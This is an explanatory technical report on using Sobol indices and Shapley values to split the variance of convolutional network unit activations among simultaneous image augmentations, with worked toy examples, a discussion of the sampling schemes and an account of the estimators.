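# Sobol Indices and Shapley Values for Neural Network Units under Simultaneous Input Augmentations

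## Units, augmentations and shares of variance

Sobol indices and Shapley values are two related ways of dividing the variance of a number among the random inputs that produce it. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a rule for splitting a team's earnings among its members. Ilya Sobol' published his indices in the early 1990s for use in sensitivity analysis, where people who run large computer models want to know which inputs matter. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes sensitivity analysis as the study of how uncertainty in a model's output divides among the sources of uncertainty in its input. A typical subject is a flood model, whose inputs include river flow and dyke height.

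Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, applied Sobol indices and Shapley values to the inside of neural networks. Blurring a photograph, removing its colour and erasing part of it, all at once, changes thousands of numbers inside a network that recognises objects. They estimated how much of the variation in each number comes from the blur, how much from the loss of colour and how much from the erasing.

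### Units and augmentations

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer applies a set of small filters at every position of the previous layer's output, and each filter produces one grid of numbers, called an output channel. In this report, a *unit* is one output channel, and an *activation* is the number a unit produces at one position for one input image. Layers near the network's output are usually fully connected, so their units have no grid and produce just one activation per image.

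A *checkpoint* is a point in the network where Kharyuk and colleagues record activations. The first checkpoint in AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier, yields 46,656 activations, from 64 units at 27 by 27 positions. Across all checkpoints, AlexNet yields 205,672 activations, and the study's other two networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, yield 553,448 and 1,539,560. Each activation gets its own set of indices. A unit's indices for one augmentation, such as erasing, can be laid out on the unit's grid to form a *sensitivity map*, which shows where in the image area the unit responds to that augmentation.

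An *augmentation* is a deliberate change to an input image. The term comes from training, where engineers enlarge a dataset by adding flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of its images. Kharyuk and colleagues instead use augmentations to provoke a response in the network and measure it. Their first set consists of erasing a rectangle, sharpening by a fixed factor, rolling the pixels horizontally and vertically, converting to grayscale, and Gaussian blur. Their second set consists of changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, a horizontal flip, a rotation, and a blur confined to a random ellipse.

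Rotation has one parameter, the angle, while erasing has four: the two coordinates of the rectangle's centre, its size and its aspect ratio. The study merges all the parameters of each augmentation into a single *sensitivity variable*, so erasing counts as one variable. It also includes the image's class, the part of the dataset the image comes from, and the order in which the augmentations are applied as variables.

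### Why change several things at once

The simpler and more obvious experiment would be to blur the image and measure the unit's activation, then return to the original image, shift its hue and measure again. Sensitivity analysts call this moving one factor at a time. It is appealing because if only one thing changed, the response must come from that thing. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that around a third still did their sensitivity analysis this way.

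It fails when the inputs interact, meaning that the effect of changing two of them together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are easy to find among augmentations. For example, reducing the saturation nearly to zero leaves the picture almost grey, so a shift of hue then changes very little.

A toy unit shows how badly the simple experiment can mislead. Let its activation be

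$$f = 2a + b + 2ab,$$

where $a$ and $b$ each stand for an augmentation, with the value $+1$ if it is on and $-1$ if it is off. With both off, the activation is $-1$. Switch on $a$ alone and it is still $-1$. Switch on $b$ alone and it falls to $-3$. An experimenter who stopped there would report that the unit ignores $a$ and that $b$ lowers it by 2, and would expect $-3$ with both on. The actual value is $5$. As the rest of this section works out, $a$ is in fact the more important of the two inputs by every measure.

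Another argument against changing one input at a time is geometric. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis (2010)* introduced it, and Saltelli and colleagues repeat it. The possible settings of three inputs form a cube, with the unaltered case at the centre. Changing one input at a time reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners, so every point tried lies within the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills about half the volume. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills less than 0.25% of the space, and the experiment leaves the rest unexplored. This doesn't matter for a linear model, because an input has the same effect everywhere, but a neural network is not linear.

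### Splitting the variance

The inputs therefore have to vary together, and their effects have to be separated afterwards. The method for separating them comes from agriculture. *Sobol' Indices* (Owen, 2016) introduces it with a made-up table of potato yields for three fertilisers and four varieties. The average yield is 123.0 kg. The third fertiliser adds 19.4 kg on average, and the first variety subtracts 1.1 kg. If these effects simply added up, the yield for that combination would be 141.3 kg, but the table gives 151.8 kg. The difference of 10.5 kg is the interaction, the extra yield from combining this fertiliser with this variety beyond their separate average effects.

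The same accounting works for any function of independent random inputs whose variance is finite. Write one activation as $f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the sensitivity variables. Then

$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d).$$

The constant $f_0$ is the mean of $f$. The main effect $f_i(x_i) = E[f \mid x_i] - f_0$ is the change in that mean when $x_i$ is fixed at a particular value and the other variables vary freely. The pair term $f_{ij} = E[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_0 - f_i - f_j$ is the joint effect of the two variables beyond their main effects, and the higher terms follow the same pattern. Wassily Hoeffding used this decomposition in 1948, and Sobol' arrived at it independently in 1969. Statisticians call it the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance).

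Its useful property is that each term averages to zero over any one of its own variables. Multiply two different terms together and take the mean, and the result is zero, because at least one variable appears in only one of them. When one squares $f - f_0$ to get the variance, all the cross products therefore vanish and only the squares remain:

$$V(f) = \sum_{u} V_u,$$

where $u$ runs over all non-empty sets of variables and $V_u$, the *partial variance* of the set, is the variance of $f_u$. The argument needs independent inputs; one of the study's two sampling schemes does not provide them.

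If $a$ and $b$ are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, the decomposition can be read directly from the toy unit's formula. The mean is 0, the main effects are $2a$ and $b$, and the interaction is $2ab$. Their variances are 4, 1 and 4, which add up to 9. Computing the variance from the four possible activations, $-1$, $-1$, $-3$ and $5$, gives the same result, since their squares add up to 36 and a quarter of that is 9.

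### First-order and total Sobol indices

Two inputs give three partial variances. The second augmentation set has ten variables, seven augmentations and three others, which give 1,023 partial variances for each activation. That is too many to read, so Sobol indices condense them to two numbers per variable.

The *first-order index* is the share of variance that a variable explains alone:

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{V(f)} = \frac{V\big(E[f \mid x_i]\big)}{V(f)}.$$

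Saltelli and colleagues describe the first-order Sobol index of $x_i$ as the fraction by which the variance would shrink, on average, if one could fix $x_i$.

The *total index* adds every interaction in which the variable takes part:

$$T_i = \frac{1}{V(f)} \sum_{u \ni i} V_u = \frac{E\big[V(f \mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{V(f)},$$

where $x_{\sim i}$ means all the variables except $x_i$. It is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if one fixed everything else. Owen offers a more dramatic reading, in which an adversary controls $x_i$ and the total index measures the most damage the adversary can do.

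A variable with a large $S_i$ matters, but one with a small $S_i$ may still matter through its interactions with other variables. Concluding that a variable is unimportant therefore requires a small $T_i$. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, describe the usual practice of simplifying the model by freezing a variable at its mean if its total index is close to zero.

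In the toy unit, $S_a = 4/9 \approx 0.44$ and $S_b = 1/9 \approx 0.11$. The total indices are $T_a = (4+4)/9 \approx 0.89$ and $T_b = (1+4)/9 \approx 0.56$. The definition of $T_a$ gives the same value. With $b = -1$, the activation is $-1$ whatever the value of $a$, so the remaining variance is 0. With $b = +1$, the activation is $1 + 4a$, which has a variance of 16. The average of the two is 8, and dividing by the total variance of 9 gives $T_a = 8/9$.

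### The Shapley value

First-order Sobol indices exclude interactions, while total indices count each interaction once for every augmentation involved. Shapley values divide each interaction among the augmentations involved, so it is counted only once in total.

Shapley's original problem was about teams. In an example on Owen's slides, A, B and C would each earn 4 million francs alone. A and B together would earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. A's share is the average amount by which the total rises when A joins, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one by one. Over the six orders, the rises are 4, 4, 5, 6, 4 and 4 million, so A gets 4.5 million. By the same method, B gets 5 million and C gets 5.5 million, and the three shares add up to 15 million.

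Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the team's total earnings (efficiency). Members who contribute equally to every possible team get equal shares (symmetry). A member who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy). If the team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares from the two games (additivity).

To share out variance, let the variables be the members, and let the worth of a set $v$ be the variance it explains, $\mathrm{val}(v) = V(E[f \mid x_v])$. The general formula, divided here by $V(f)$ to give a share, is

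$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{V(f)} \cdot \frac{1}{d} \sum_{v \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|v|}^{-1} \big( \mathrm{val}(v \cup \{i\}) - \mathrm{val}(v) \big).$$

Statisticians call the result a Shapley effect. For independent inputs it reduces to something much simpler, which Owen proved in 2014 and Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate as a theorem:

$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{V(f)} \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{V_u}{|u|}.$$

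Each interaction's variance is split equally among the variables in it, which follows from the four conditions. The worth of a set $v$ is the sum of the partial variances $V_u$ over all subsets $u$ of $v$, so each $V_u$ can be treated as a separate game that is worth $V_u$ when every member of $u$ is present and zero otherwise. Variables outside $u$ contribute nothing to this game, so their share is zero. Variables inside $u$ are interchangeable, so their shares are equal. By additivity, a variable's total share is the sum of its shares over all the games.

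Owen's ordering result follows at once:

$$S_i \le Sh_i \le T_i.$$

All three quantities include $V_i$ in full. The first-order index gives the interactions a weight of zero, the total index gives them a weight of one, and the Shapley value gives them a weight in between. When the inputs are independent, the first-order index is therefore never larger than the Shapley value, which is never larger than the total index. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects (2024)* notes that this order can reverse when the inputs are correlated, even in a linear model with two Gaussian inputs.

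For the toy unit, half of the interaction's 4 goes to each input:

| | First-order index | Shapley value | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4/9 (0.44) | 6/9 (0.67) | 8/9 (0.89) |
| $b$ | 1/9 (0.11) | 3/9 (0.33) | 5/9 (0.56) |
| Sum | 5/9 (0.56) | 1 | 13/9 (1.44) |

In the first row, input $a$ explains 44% of the variance alone and contributes to 89% of it. Splitting the joint part evenly between the inputs gives $a$ a share of 67%. Freezing input $b$ would be a mistake despite its small first-order index of 0.11, because it contributes to more than half of the variance. The gap between the first-order and total index is 4/9 in both rows because there is only one interaction and it involves both inputs.

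The total indices sum to 1.44, which is more than one because both include the interaction. In general, each partial variance is counted once for every variable in its set, so the sum equals the average number of variables per term, with each term weighted by its share of the variance. The sum would be exactly 1 if there were no interactions. The first-order indices leave out the interaction, so their sum falls short of one by its share, 4/9.

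Shapley values always sum to one, which makes them convenient to plot and compare, but they do not show how much of each share comes from interaction. For example, $f = a + b$ has no interaction and $f = ab$ is pure interaction, yet both give Shapley values of 0.5 for each input. The Sobol indices distinguish the two functions. In the sum, the first-order and total indices are all 0.5, while in the product the first-order indices are 0 and the total indices are 1.

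### Two other uses of Shapley values

SHAP, a popular machine learning method based on Shapley values, explains one prediction at a time by dividing the difference between that prediction and the average prediction among the input features. In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) distinguish SHAP from variance-based Shapley values by the quantity each divides. SHAP's quantity is defined for a single input, while variance is defined over the whole distribution of inputs.

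Shapley values can also be calculated with the network's units as the players. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) disable units in many combinations and calculate what each contributes to the network's output. Kharyuk and colleagues instead leave the network intact when they compute their values, and divide each unit's variance among changes to the image.

### Shares, sizes and ranges

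Every entry in the table above is a share of variance, so multiplying the toy activation by a thousand changes none of them. A unit whose activation barely varies can therefore have a Shapley value of 0.9 for blur, if blur causes most of that variation. Owen makes the same point about physical models, noting that the normalised indices have no units of measurement and that anyone who needs an answer in metres or volts must go back to the variances themselves. Kharyuk and colleagues record variances and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean). They found no connection between the units most sensitive to a single augmentation and the units where either quantity was high.

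An input's share also depends on how much variance the other inputs contribute. Adding an independent third input to the toy unit gives $f = 2a + b + 2ab + 3c$, where $c$ is again $+1$ or $-1$. The total variance doubles to 18 and every index for $a$ and $b$ halves, although the unit responds to them exactly as before. An index of 0.3 for blur in the first augmentation set and an index of 0.3 for brightness in the second therefore do not imply equally strong responses.

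The shares of variance also depend on the range chosen for each input. If $a$ in the original toy unit takes the values $\pm\tfrac{1}{4}$ instead of $\pm 1$, a gentler version of the same augmentation, the partial variances become 0.25, 1 and 0.25. The Shapley value of $a$ drops from 0.67 to 0.25, and $b$ becomes the dominant input, although the function is unchanged. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty (2018)* cites an earlier demonstration of such a reordering. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty (2018)* proposes, as a routine precaution, starting with wide ranges that put more probability near the best guess, then checking how far the indices move when the distributions change.

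Augmentations often have no best-guess value, because nothing in nature determines how much blur an image should have. Kharyuk and colleagues draw the brightness factor uniformly between 0.1 and 2.5 and the contrast factor between 0.01 and 3.5, ranges that include nearly black and nearly flat grey images. They rotate images by at most ten degrees in either direction. A low share of variance for rotation in their maps therefore applies only to slightly tilted photographs, and the same unit might respond quite differently to an upside-down one.

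## How simultaneous augmentations are sampled

The share of a unit's variance attributed to blur depends on how much the blur varies and on which other augmentations are applied to the image. Kharyuk and colleagues therefore had to decide how to generate randomly augmented images before computing any shares, and they use two schemes. In the *all-applied scheme*, every image goes through every augmentation in the set, in a random order. In the *switched scheme*, each augmentation is randomly turned on or off for each image. They computed the Sobol indices under the all-applied scheme and the Shapley values under the switched scheme, and the reason they give for doing so is only partly right.

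### What varies, and how far

| Set | Augmentation | What varies at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Erasing | Centre (at least a fifth of the width or height from each edge), scale factor (0.02 to 0.33), aspect ratio (0.3 to 3.3) |
| 1 | Sharpening | No parameter (the factor is always 1.5) |
| 1 | Rolling | Horizontal and vertical shift, each up to a fifth of the image |
| 1 | Grayscale | No parameter |
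| 1 | Gaussian blur | Width of the blur (0.1 to 2 pixels) |
| 2 | Brightness | Factor (0.1 to 2.5) |
| 2 | Contrast | Factor (0.01 to 3.5) |
| 2 | Saturation | Factor (0.01 to 3.5) |
| 2 | Hue | Shift (−0.5 to 0.5) |
| 2 | Horizontal flip | No parameter |
| 2 | Rotation | Angle (−10 to 10 degrees) |
| 2 | Local blur | Tilt of the ellipse (−15 to 15 degrees), its two half-axes (10 to 32 pixels), position of its centre (up to 32 pixels off) |

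Nearly all of these draws are uniform over the range, so they are not centred on the original photograph. A factor of 1 leaves contrast unchanged, but about 72% of draws between 0.01 and 3.5 are above 1, so the typical altered image has more contrast than the original. Saturation and, to a lesser extent, brightness also tend to increase. The hue range covers the whole colour wheel, since a shift of 0.5 in either direction turns each colour into its opposite.

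Sharpening, grayscale and the horizontal flip have no parameter to vary. If the scheme flipped every image, the flip would cause no variance, and its share would be zero however the unit responded to flips. Kharyuk and colleagues therefore give these augmentations an on/off switch even in the "all-applied" scheme, so that scheme does not always apply every augmentation.

### Class, partition and order

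The images come from the ImageNet challenge dataset, and the first of the three extra variables, class, covers all 1,000 of its classes. Kharyuk and colleagues decided against a separate variable for each class because that would have added too many dimensions to be practical.

The *partition* variable determines, with equal probability, whether an image comes from the training set, which the network learned from, or the validation set, which engineers hold out for tuning and testing. ImageNet's smallest class has 732 training images, so Kharyuk and colleagues keep 732 from every class, along with all 50 validation images per class. This gives pools of 732,000 training images and 50,000 validation images. If every image in a pool is equally likely, a given validation image is drawn about fifteen times as often as a given training image.

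The *order* variable is there because swapping two augmentations often changes the result. Kharyuk and colleagues illustrate this with rotation and erasing. If you erase an upright rectangle and then rotate the image by 10 degrees, the blank patch tilts with the image. If the patch's centre was 60 pixels from the middle of the image, it also moves by about 10 pixels. If you rotate first, the patch stays upright and where its parameters put it.

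Erasing and rotation are never combined in the experiments, since erasing belongs to set 1 and rotation to set 2, but order also matters within each set. In set 1, blurring softens the edges of the blank patch only if it comes after erasing. In set 2, a flip turns a clockwise tilt into an anticlockwise one, so the result depends on whether the flip comes before or after the rotation. For some pairs, such as grayscale and rolling, the order makes no difference.

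Five augmentations have 120 possible orders and seven have 5,040. The order variable takes each of them with equal probability.

### Every augmentation at once

To produce one input, the all-applied scheme samples a class, a partition, an order and a full set of parameters. It selects a photograph of that class from that partition and applies the augmentations to it in the sampled order. One *forward pass*, a single run of the network on that input, gives the activations of all units.

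Write $c$ for the class, $s$ for the partition, $\sigma$ for the order, and $\theta_i$ for all the parameters of augmentation $i$, with $m$ augmentations in the set. The scheme's distribution is

$$p(c, s, \sigma, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_m) = p(c)\,p(s)\,p(\sigma) \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(\theta_i).$$

Under the all-applied scheme, the augmentations and the image's class are independent, so the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Knowing that the scheme has made an image very dark, for example, doesn't help predict its hue shift or its class. The variance decomposition behind the Sobol indices requires this independence, so the indices are true shares of variance under this scheme.

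Kharyuk and colleagues warn that an image is likely to stop being representative of the original data after too many transformations. The ranges in the table suggest that this happens to almost every image in set 2. More than 99% of the images have at least one strong distortion of colour or light, if we count as strong any brightness, contrast or saturation factor outside the range 0.5 to 1.5, or any hue shift of more than 0.1 in either direction. A hue shift alone, over the range in the table, cuts AlexNet's accuracy on validation images from 56% to 34%. Kharyuk and colleagues report accuracy only for single augmentations, so we don't know how much the networks still recognise after all seven.

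Extreme settings also change how much the other augmentations affect the image. When brightness is reduced to a tenth, the image is so dark that contrast, hue and local blur barely alter the pixels. This appears in the indices as interaction with brightness, even if the unit only responds to the pixels it receives.

### Switching augmentations on and off

The switched scheme makes milder images by leaving some augmentations out. For each augmentation it draws a random number $r_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold $\tau_i$. If $r_i$ is above the threshold, the switch $\gamma_i$ is 1 and the scheme draws the parameters from their usual ranges. Otherwise the switch is 0 and the parameters take the value $\theta_i^0$ that leaves the image alone, such as a rotation of 0 degrees or a brightness factor of 1. The threshold is thus the probability of skipping the augmentation.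 As a formula,

$$p(c, s, \sigma, r_1, \theta_1, \dots, r_m, \theta_m) = p(c)\,p(s)\,p(\sigma) \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(r_i, \theta_i),$$

$$p(r_i, \theta_i) = (1 - \gamma_i)\,\delta(\theta_i - \theta_i^0) + \gamma_i\, p(\theta_i), \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i > \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for a distribution with all its probability at a single point. Statisticians call this kind of mixture *spike-and-slab*. The spike is the probability placed on "no change", and the slab is the probability spread over the ordinary range.

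Kharyuk and colleagues give no values for the thresholds. If every switch were on half the time, an image from set 2 would receive 3.5 augmentations on average, and one image in 128 would receive none. About 18% of images would be mild in the sense used above, compared with less than 1% under the all-applied scheme.

### Where the dependence lies

Kharyuk and colleagues write that "independence between the variables is lost" in the switched scheme because the parameters of each augmentation depend on its switch. They conclude that the variance decomposition then gives unreliable results and that Shapley values, which can handle dependent inputs, should be used instead.

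The rotation switch and the angle are indeed dependent, since the angle must be zero if the switch is off, and the switch must be on if the angle is 7 degrees. This is a problem for Sobol indices. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that with dependent inputs the decomposition is no longer unique, and a Sobol index can no longer be read as a percentage of variance explained.

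For example, suppose a switch turns rotation on half the time. The angle is 0 when the switch is off, and $-10$ or $+10$ degrees with equal probability when it is on. A unit's activation is 1 if the image is rotated and 0 if it is upright. Knowing either the switch or the angle fixes the activation, so each alone explains all the variance, and both first-order indices are 1. For the indices to add up to 1, the interaction between the two must be $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, or minus 100% of the variance. Both total indices are 0, because fixing either variable leaves no variance for the other to cause. A total index of 0 is hard to interpret for an input whose first-order index is 1.

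However, the example involves just one augmentation. The distribution of the switched scheme is still a product over augmentations, and only $r_i$ and $\theta_i$ for the same augmentation depend on each other. For example, whether rotation is switched on is independent of the brightness augmentation. If each pair is treated as a single variable $A_i = (r_i, \theta_i)$, then $A_1, \dots, A_m$ are independent of one another and of the class, the partition and the order.

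That is enough for the Sobol indices to work, because the decomposition requires the variables to be independent but allows each one to be a group of numbers. Broto, Bachoc and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables*, explain that if the groups are independent, the decomposition holds for them and their Sobol indices are non-negative and easy to estimate, even when variables within a group are dependent. Treating dependent inputs as a group goes back at least to Jacques, Lavergne and Devictor (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis in presence of model uncertainty and correlated inputs*. In the example, the first-order and total indices of rotation as a group are both 1, which is clearly correct.

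Kharyuk and colleagues define a sensitivity variable in the switched scheme as the switch and the parameters merged. By that definition, their sensitivity variables are independent in both schemes. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, object to grouping because an analyst may want an index for each input. That objection is fair for a flood model, where two correlated inputs might be separate physical quantities, but it has little force here because nobody is asking for the separate importance of the rotation switch and the rotation angle.

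One can also remove the dependence inside each pair by drawing the switch and the angle independently, always from their full ranges, and ignoring the angle when the switch is off. The network receives the same distribution of images as before, but all the variables are now independent. In the example, the switch then has an index of 1 and the angle has an index of 0, because the direction of the tilt never affects this unit.

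Iooss and Prieur describe a general version of this method for continuous inputs, the Rosenblatt transform, which builds dependent variables from independent ones by generating them one at a time, but the results can depend on which variable comes first. For a switch and an angle, the order is obvious because the switch determines whether to rotate at all, and the angle only determines how far.

### What Shapley values still offer

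Kharyuk and colleagues' argument works better for the calculation they actually ran. Their sample counts for the Shapley values use 15 variables for set 1 and 20 for set 2, which matches counting every switch and parameter separately (five switches, seven parameters and three extra variables in set 1, and seven, ten and three in set 2). At that level the inputs are dependent, and Shapley values are a sensible choice. In the example, Shapley values give the switch and the angle half of the variance each, instead of 100%, 100% and minus 100%. But the maps show augmentations, so the values for each switch and its parameters have to be added together afterwards. Grouping these variables from the start would have avoided the problem.

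The remaining reason to use Shapley values is that they are convenient, because each augmentation gets a single non-negative number and these numbers sum to one.

Shapley values would be harder to replace if the augmentations depended on each other. For example, if a designer applied exactly three of the seven augmentations in set 2 to every image, brightness would be on with probability 3/7, but with probability 1/3 given that hue was on. The augmentations would also be dependent if someone chose their parameters to imitate real photographs, where poor light tends to make images both dark and blurred. Grouping would not help with the three-of-seven rule, because all seven augmentations would fall into one group and the analysis could not separate their effects.

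Even then, an augmentation could get a share without affecting the unit. Iooss and Prieur repeat Owen and Prieur's result that two inputs get the same Shapley value if they determine each other exactly. Imagine a scheme that always switches grayscale and sharpening on together, and a unit that responds only to colour. Sharpening would get the same share as grayscale, although it has no effect on the unit.

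### Two measures under two distributions

Using a different sampling scheme for each measure makes the measures harder to compare. If a unit's first-order index for erasing is 0.05 and its Shapley value is 0.4, the gap could come from interactions or from the change in the images.

The difference can be large, because the all-applied scheme never shows the network an image without erasing. Consider a unit whose activation is 3 for an intact image and 1 when a rectangle of any size or position is missing. Suppose the other variables add an independent variance of 1 under both schemes. Erasing causes no variance under the all-applied scheme, so all its indices are 0. Under the switched scheme, with the switch on half the time, the activation varies between 3 and 1. This contributes a variance of 1 out of a total of 2, so the Shapley value for erasing is 0.5. A Shapley value cannot exceed the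 total index when both are computed for independent inputs under the same distribution. Here the Shapley value of 0.5 and the total index of 0 are both correct because they come from different distributions.

So the Sobol index for erasing in this study measures how much the rectangle's position, size and shape matter, not how much it matters that part of the image is missing. The problem is milder for brightness and Gaussian blur, whose ranges include settings that barely change the image. It doesn't arise for grayscale, which has an on/off switch in both schemes. The indices for grayscale and erasing therefore measure different things even within one map, because the first compares images with and without colour, while the second compares only erased images with each other.

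Kharyuk and colleagues report that the variances of the activations follow similar patterns under the two schemes. This is mildly reassuring about the totals, but it is little evidence of how each total divides among the augmentations. Since the augmentations are independent as groups, they could have made a cleaner comparison by computing Sobol indices under the switched scheme too. Any remaining gap between the two measures would then have been due to the measures themselves and to estimation error.

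### Which photograph

After the scheme draws a class and a partition, one photograph must still be chosen from 732 or 50. Kharyuk and colleagues do not state in the paper how it is chosen, and they do not include this choice among their sensitivity variables.

The decomposition treats an activation as a function of the listed variables, but two different dogs of the same breed will produce different activations even if all those variables are the same. To deal with this, the scheme could use one fixed photograph for each class and partition, which makes the activation a proper function of the listed variables but reduces the dataset to 2,000 images. It could number the photographs and treat the number as part of the class variable, so that the class's share of the variance includes differences between photographs of the same class. Or it could pick a new photograph at random for every forward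 pass, which adds variance that belongs to none of the listed variables.

The choice matters for Sobol indices, which come from comparing paired samples in which some variables keep their values while others change. If hue changes while the class stays at "beagle", the comparison isolates the effect of hue only if the beagle image also stays the same. The paper does not make clear whether it does, and this affects how far one can trust the estimates. The answer should be in the logs and sampled parameters that Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) published as a dataset, *Data for "Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks"*, or in the source code it links to.

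## Estimating Sobol indices for every unit

The first-order index of brightness depends on $E[f \mid x_i]$, a unit's average activation at one brightness setting. The direct way to estimate the index is to fix a setting, run the network on perhaps 1,000 images that differ in everything else, and repeat this for 1,000 settings. That takes a million forward passes for a single variable. Sobol' proposed comparing pairs of images that share some of their random settings, which takes far fewer passes.

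### Two matrices and their mixtures

The estimation starts with two matrices, $A$ and $B$, sampled independently in the same way. Each has $N$ rows, where $N$ is the *base sample size*, and each row fully specifies one image: its class, partition, order and augmentation parameters. For each variable $x_i$, the mixed matrix $A^{(i)}$ is a copy of $A$ with only the values of $x_i$ replaced by those from $B$.

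Row $n$ of $A^{(i)}$ now has only $x_i$ in common with row $n$ of $B$. If brightness matters to a unit, a dark setting should push its activation the same way in both images, even though they differ in everything else. At a given value of $x_i$ the two activations are independent and have the same mean, $E[f \mid x_i]$, so the mean of their product is the square of that. Averaging over $x_i$ gives

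$$E\big[f(B_n)\, f(A_n^{(i)})\big] = E\big[E[f \mid x_i]^2\big] = f_0^2 + V_i.$$

Rows of $A$ and $B$ have nothing in common, so the mean of $f(B_n) f(A_n)$ is just $f_0^2$. Subtracting it leaves $V_i$, and dividing by the estimated variance $\hat V$ gives the estimator that Saltelli, Annoni and colleagues published in 2010:

$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{\hat V} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(B_n)\big(f(A_n^{(i)}) - f(A_n)\big).$$

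The total index comes from comparing $A^{(i)}$ with $A$, where everything except $x_i$ is the same. Given those common values, the two activations are independent draws from one distribution. The mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so half of it estimates $E[V(f \mid x_{\sim i})]$, the numerator of the total index. This estimator is Michiel Jansen's, from 1999:

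$$\hat T_i = \frac{1}{\hat V} \cdot \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(f(A_n) - f(A_n^{(i)})\big)^2.$$

For the same toy unit $f = 2a + b + 2ab$, suppose a row of $A$ has $a = -1$, $b = 1$ and the same row of $B$ has $a = 1$, $b = -1$. The mixed row for $a$ is then $a = 1$, $b = 1$. The three activations are $-3$, $-1$ and $5$, so the product is $-1 \times (5 + 3) = -8$ and half the squared difference is $32$, while the true values are $4$ and $8$. Of the 16 equally likely pairs of rows, 12 give a product of zero and the other four give $-8$, $8$, $24$ and $40$. The average over all 16 is exactly 4, but the average of a small sample could easily be far from 4.

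Jansen's idea also works for the first-order index. Half the mean squared difference between $f(B_n)$ and $f(A_n^{(i)})$ estimates $V(f) - V_i$, so subtracting it from $\hat V$ gives an estimate of $V_i$. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène et al., 2021) uses Jansen's formulas for both indices. It explains a single prediction, so the variables are 121 regions of one image and the output is the score for one class.

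Evaluating the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the $d$ mixed matrices takes $N(d+2)$ forward passes. Second-order indices, which measure the interaction between two variables, need another $d$ matrices $B^{(i)}$, copies of $B$ with $x_i$ taken from $A$. A row of $B^{(i)}$ and the same row of $A^{(j)}$ share only $x_i$ and $x_j$, so their mean product is $f_0^2 + V_i + V_j + V_{ij}$, and subtracting the known terms leaves the interaction $V_{ij}$. This raises the total to $N(2d+2)$ passes. Kharyuk and colleagues used this larger design, which takes $22N$ passes instead of $12N$ for the ten variables of augmentation set 2.

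### Several columns for one augmentation

Erasing has four parameters, so it occupies four columns of each matrix. The mixed matrix for erasing takes all four columns from $B$, which treats erasing as one variable. The derivations above still hold because they do not depend on $x_i$ being a single number.

Grouping also reduces the number of forward passes. With the parameters and switches listed earlier, set 1 has 12 columns and set 2 has 14. Analysing each column separately would take $26N$ and $30N$ passes with second-order indices, while the grouped analysis takes $18N$ and $22N$. However, the grouped analysis cannot distinguish a unit's response to the size of the erased rectangle from its response to the rectangle's position.

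The choice of photograph, which is unclear in the paper, matters most for the total index. If the program picks a new photograph for every pass, the squared difference between $A$ and $A^{(i)}$ includes the difference between photographs for every variable. Suppose differences between photographs of the same class account for 30% of a unit's variance. An augmentation that has no effect on the unit would then have a total index of about 0.3 and a first-order index of about zero, so it would look like a variable that acts only through interactions. First-order estimates would stay correct on average, because the photographs in $B$ and $A^{(i)}$ would vary independently.

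### Evenly spread points

Independent random draws leave gaps and clusters. Kharyuk and colleagues instead use a *Sobol sequence*, a list of points that a fixed rule spreads evenly. Sobol' also invented these sequences, but they are separate from his indices, and the estimators work with either random points or a Sobol sequence.

The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, gives the first eight points of a two-dimensional Sobol sequence. In eighths of the unit square's side, their first coordinates are 0, 4, 6, 2, 3, 7, 5 and 1, and their second coordinates are 0, 4, 2, 6, 3, 7, 1 and 5. Each coordinate takes every value from 0 to 7 once, and each quarter of the square contains two points. The chance that eight numbers drawn at random would fall one in each eighth of the range is about 0.24%.

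The points are fully balanced only when their number is a power of two. After the first six points, for example, two quarters of the square have two points each and the other two have one each. This is why $N$ is a power of two in the study, and why an older sampler in SALib, the Python package that Kharyuk and colleagues used, warns users who choose any other number.

SALib's current sampler generates one sequence with twice as many columns as there are parameters. The left half becomes $A$ and the right half becomes $B$. In an unscrambled sequence, the first point is all zeros and the second is all halves, so $A$, $B$ and every mixture of them are identical in each of those rows, and comparing them gives no information. The older sampler avoids this by skipping the early points. The current one scrambles the sequence by default, which randomises the points but keeps them evenly spread.

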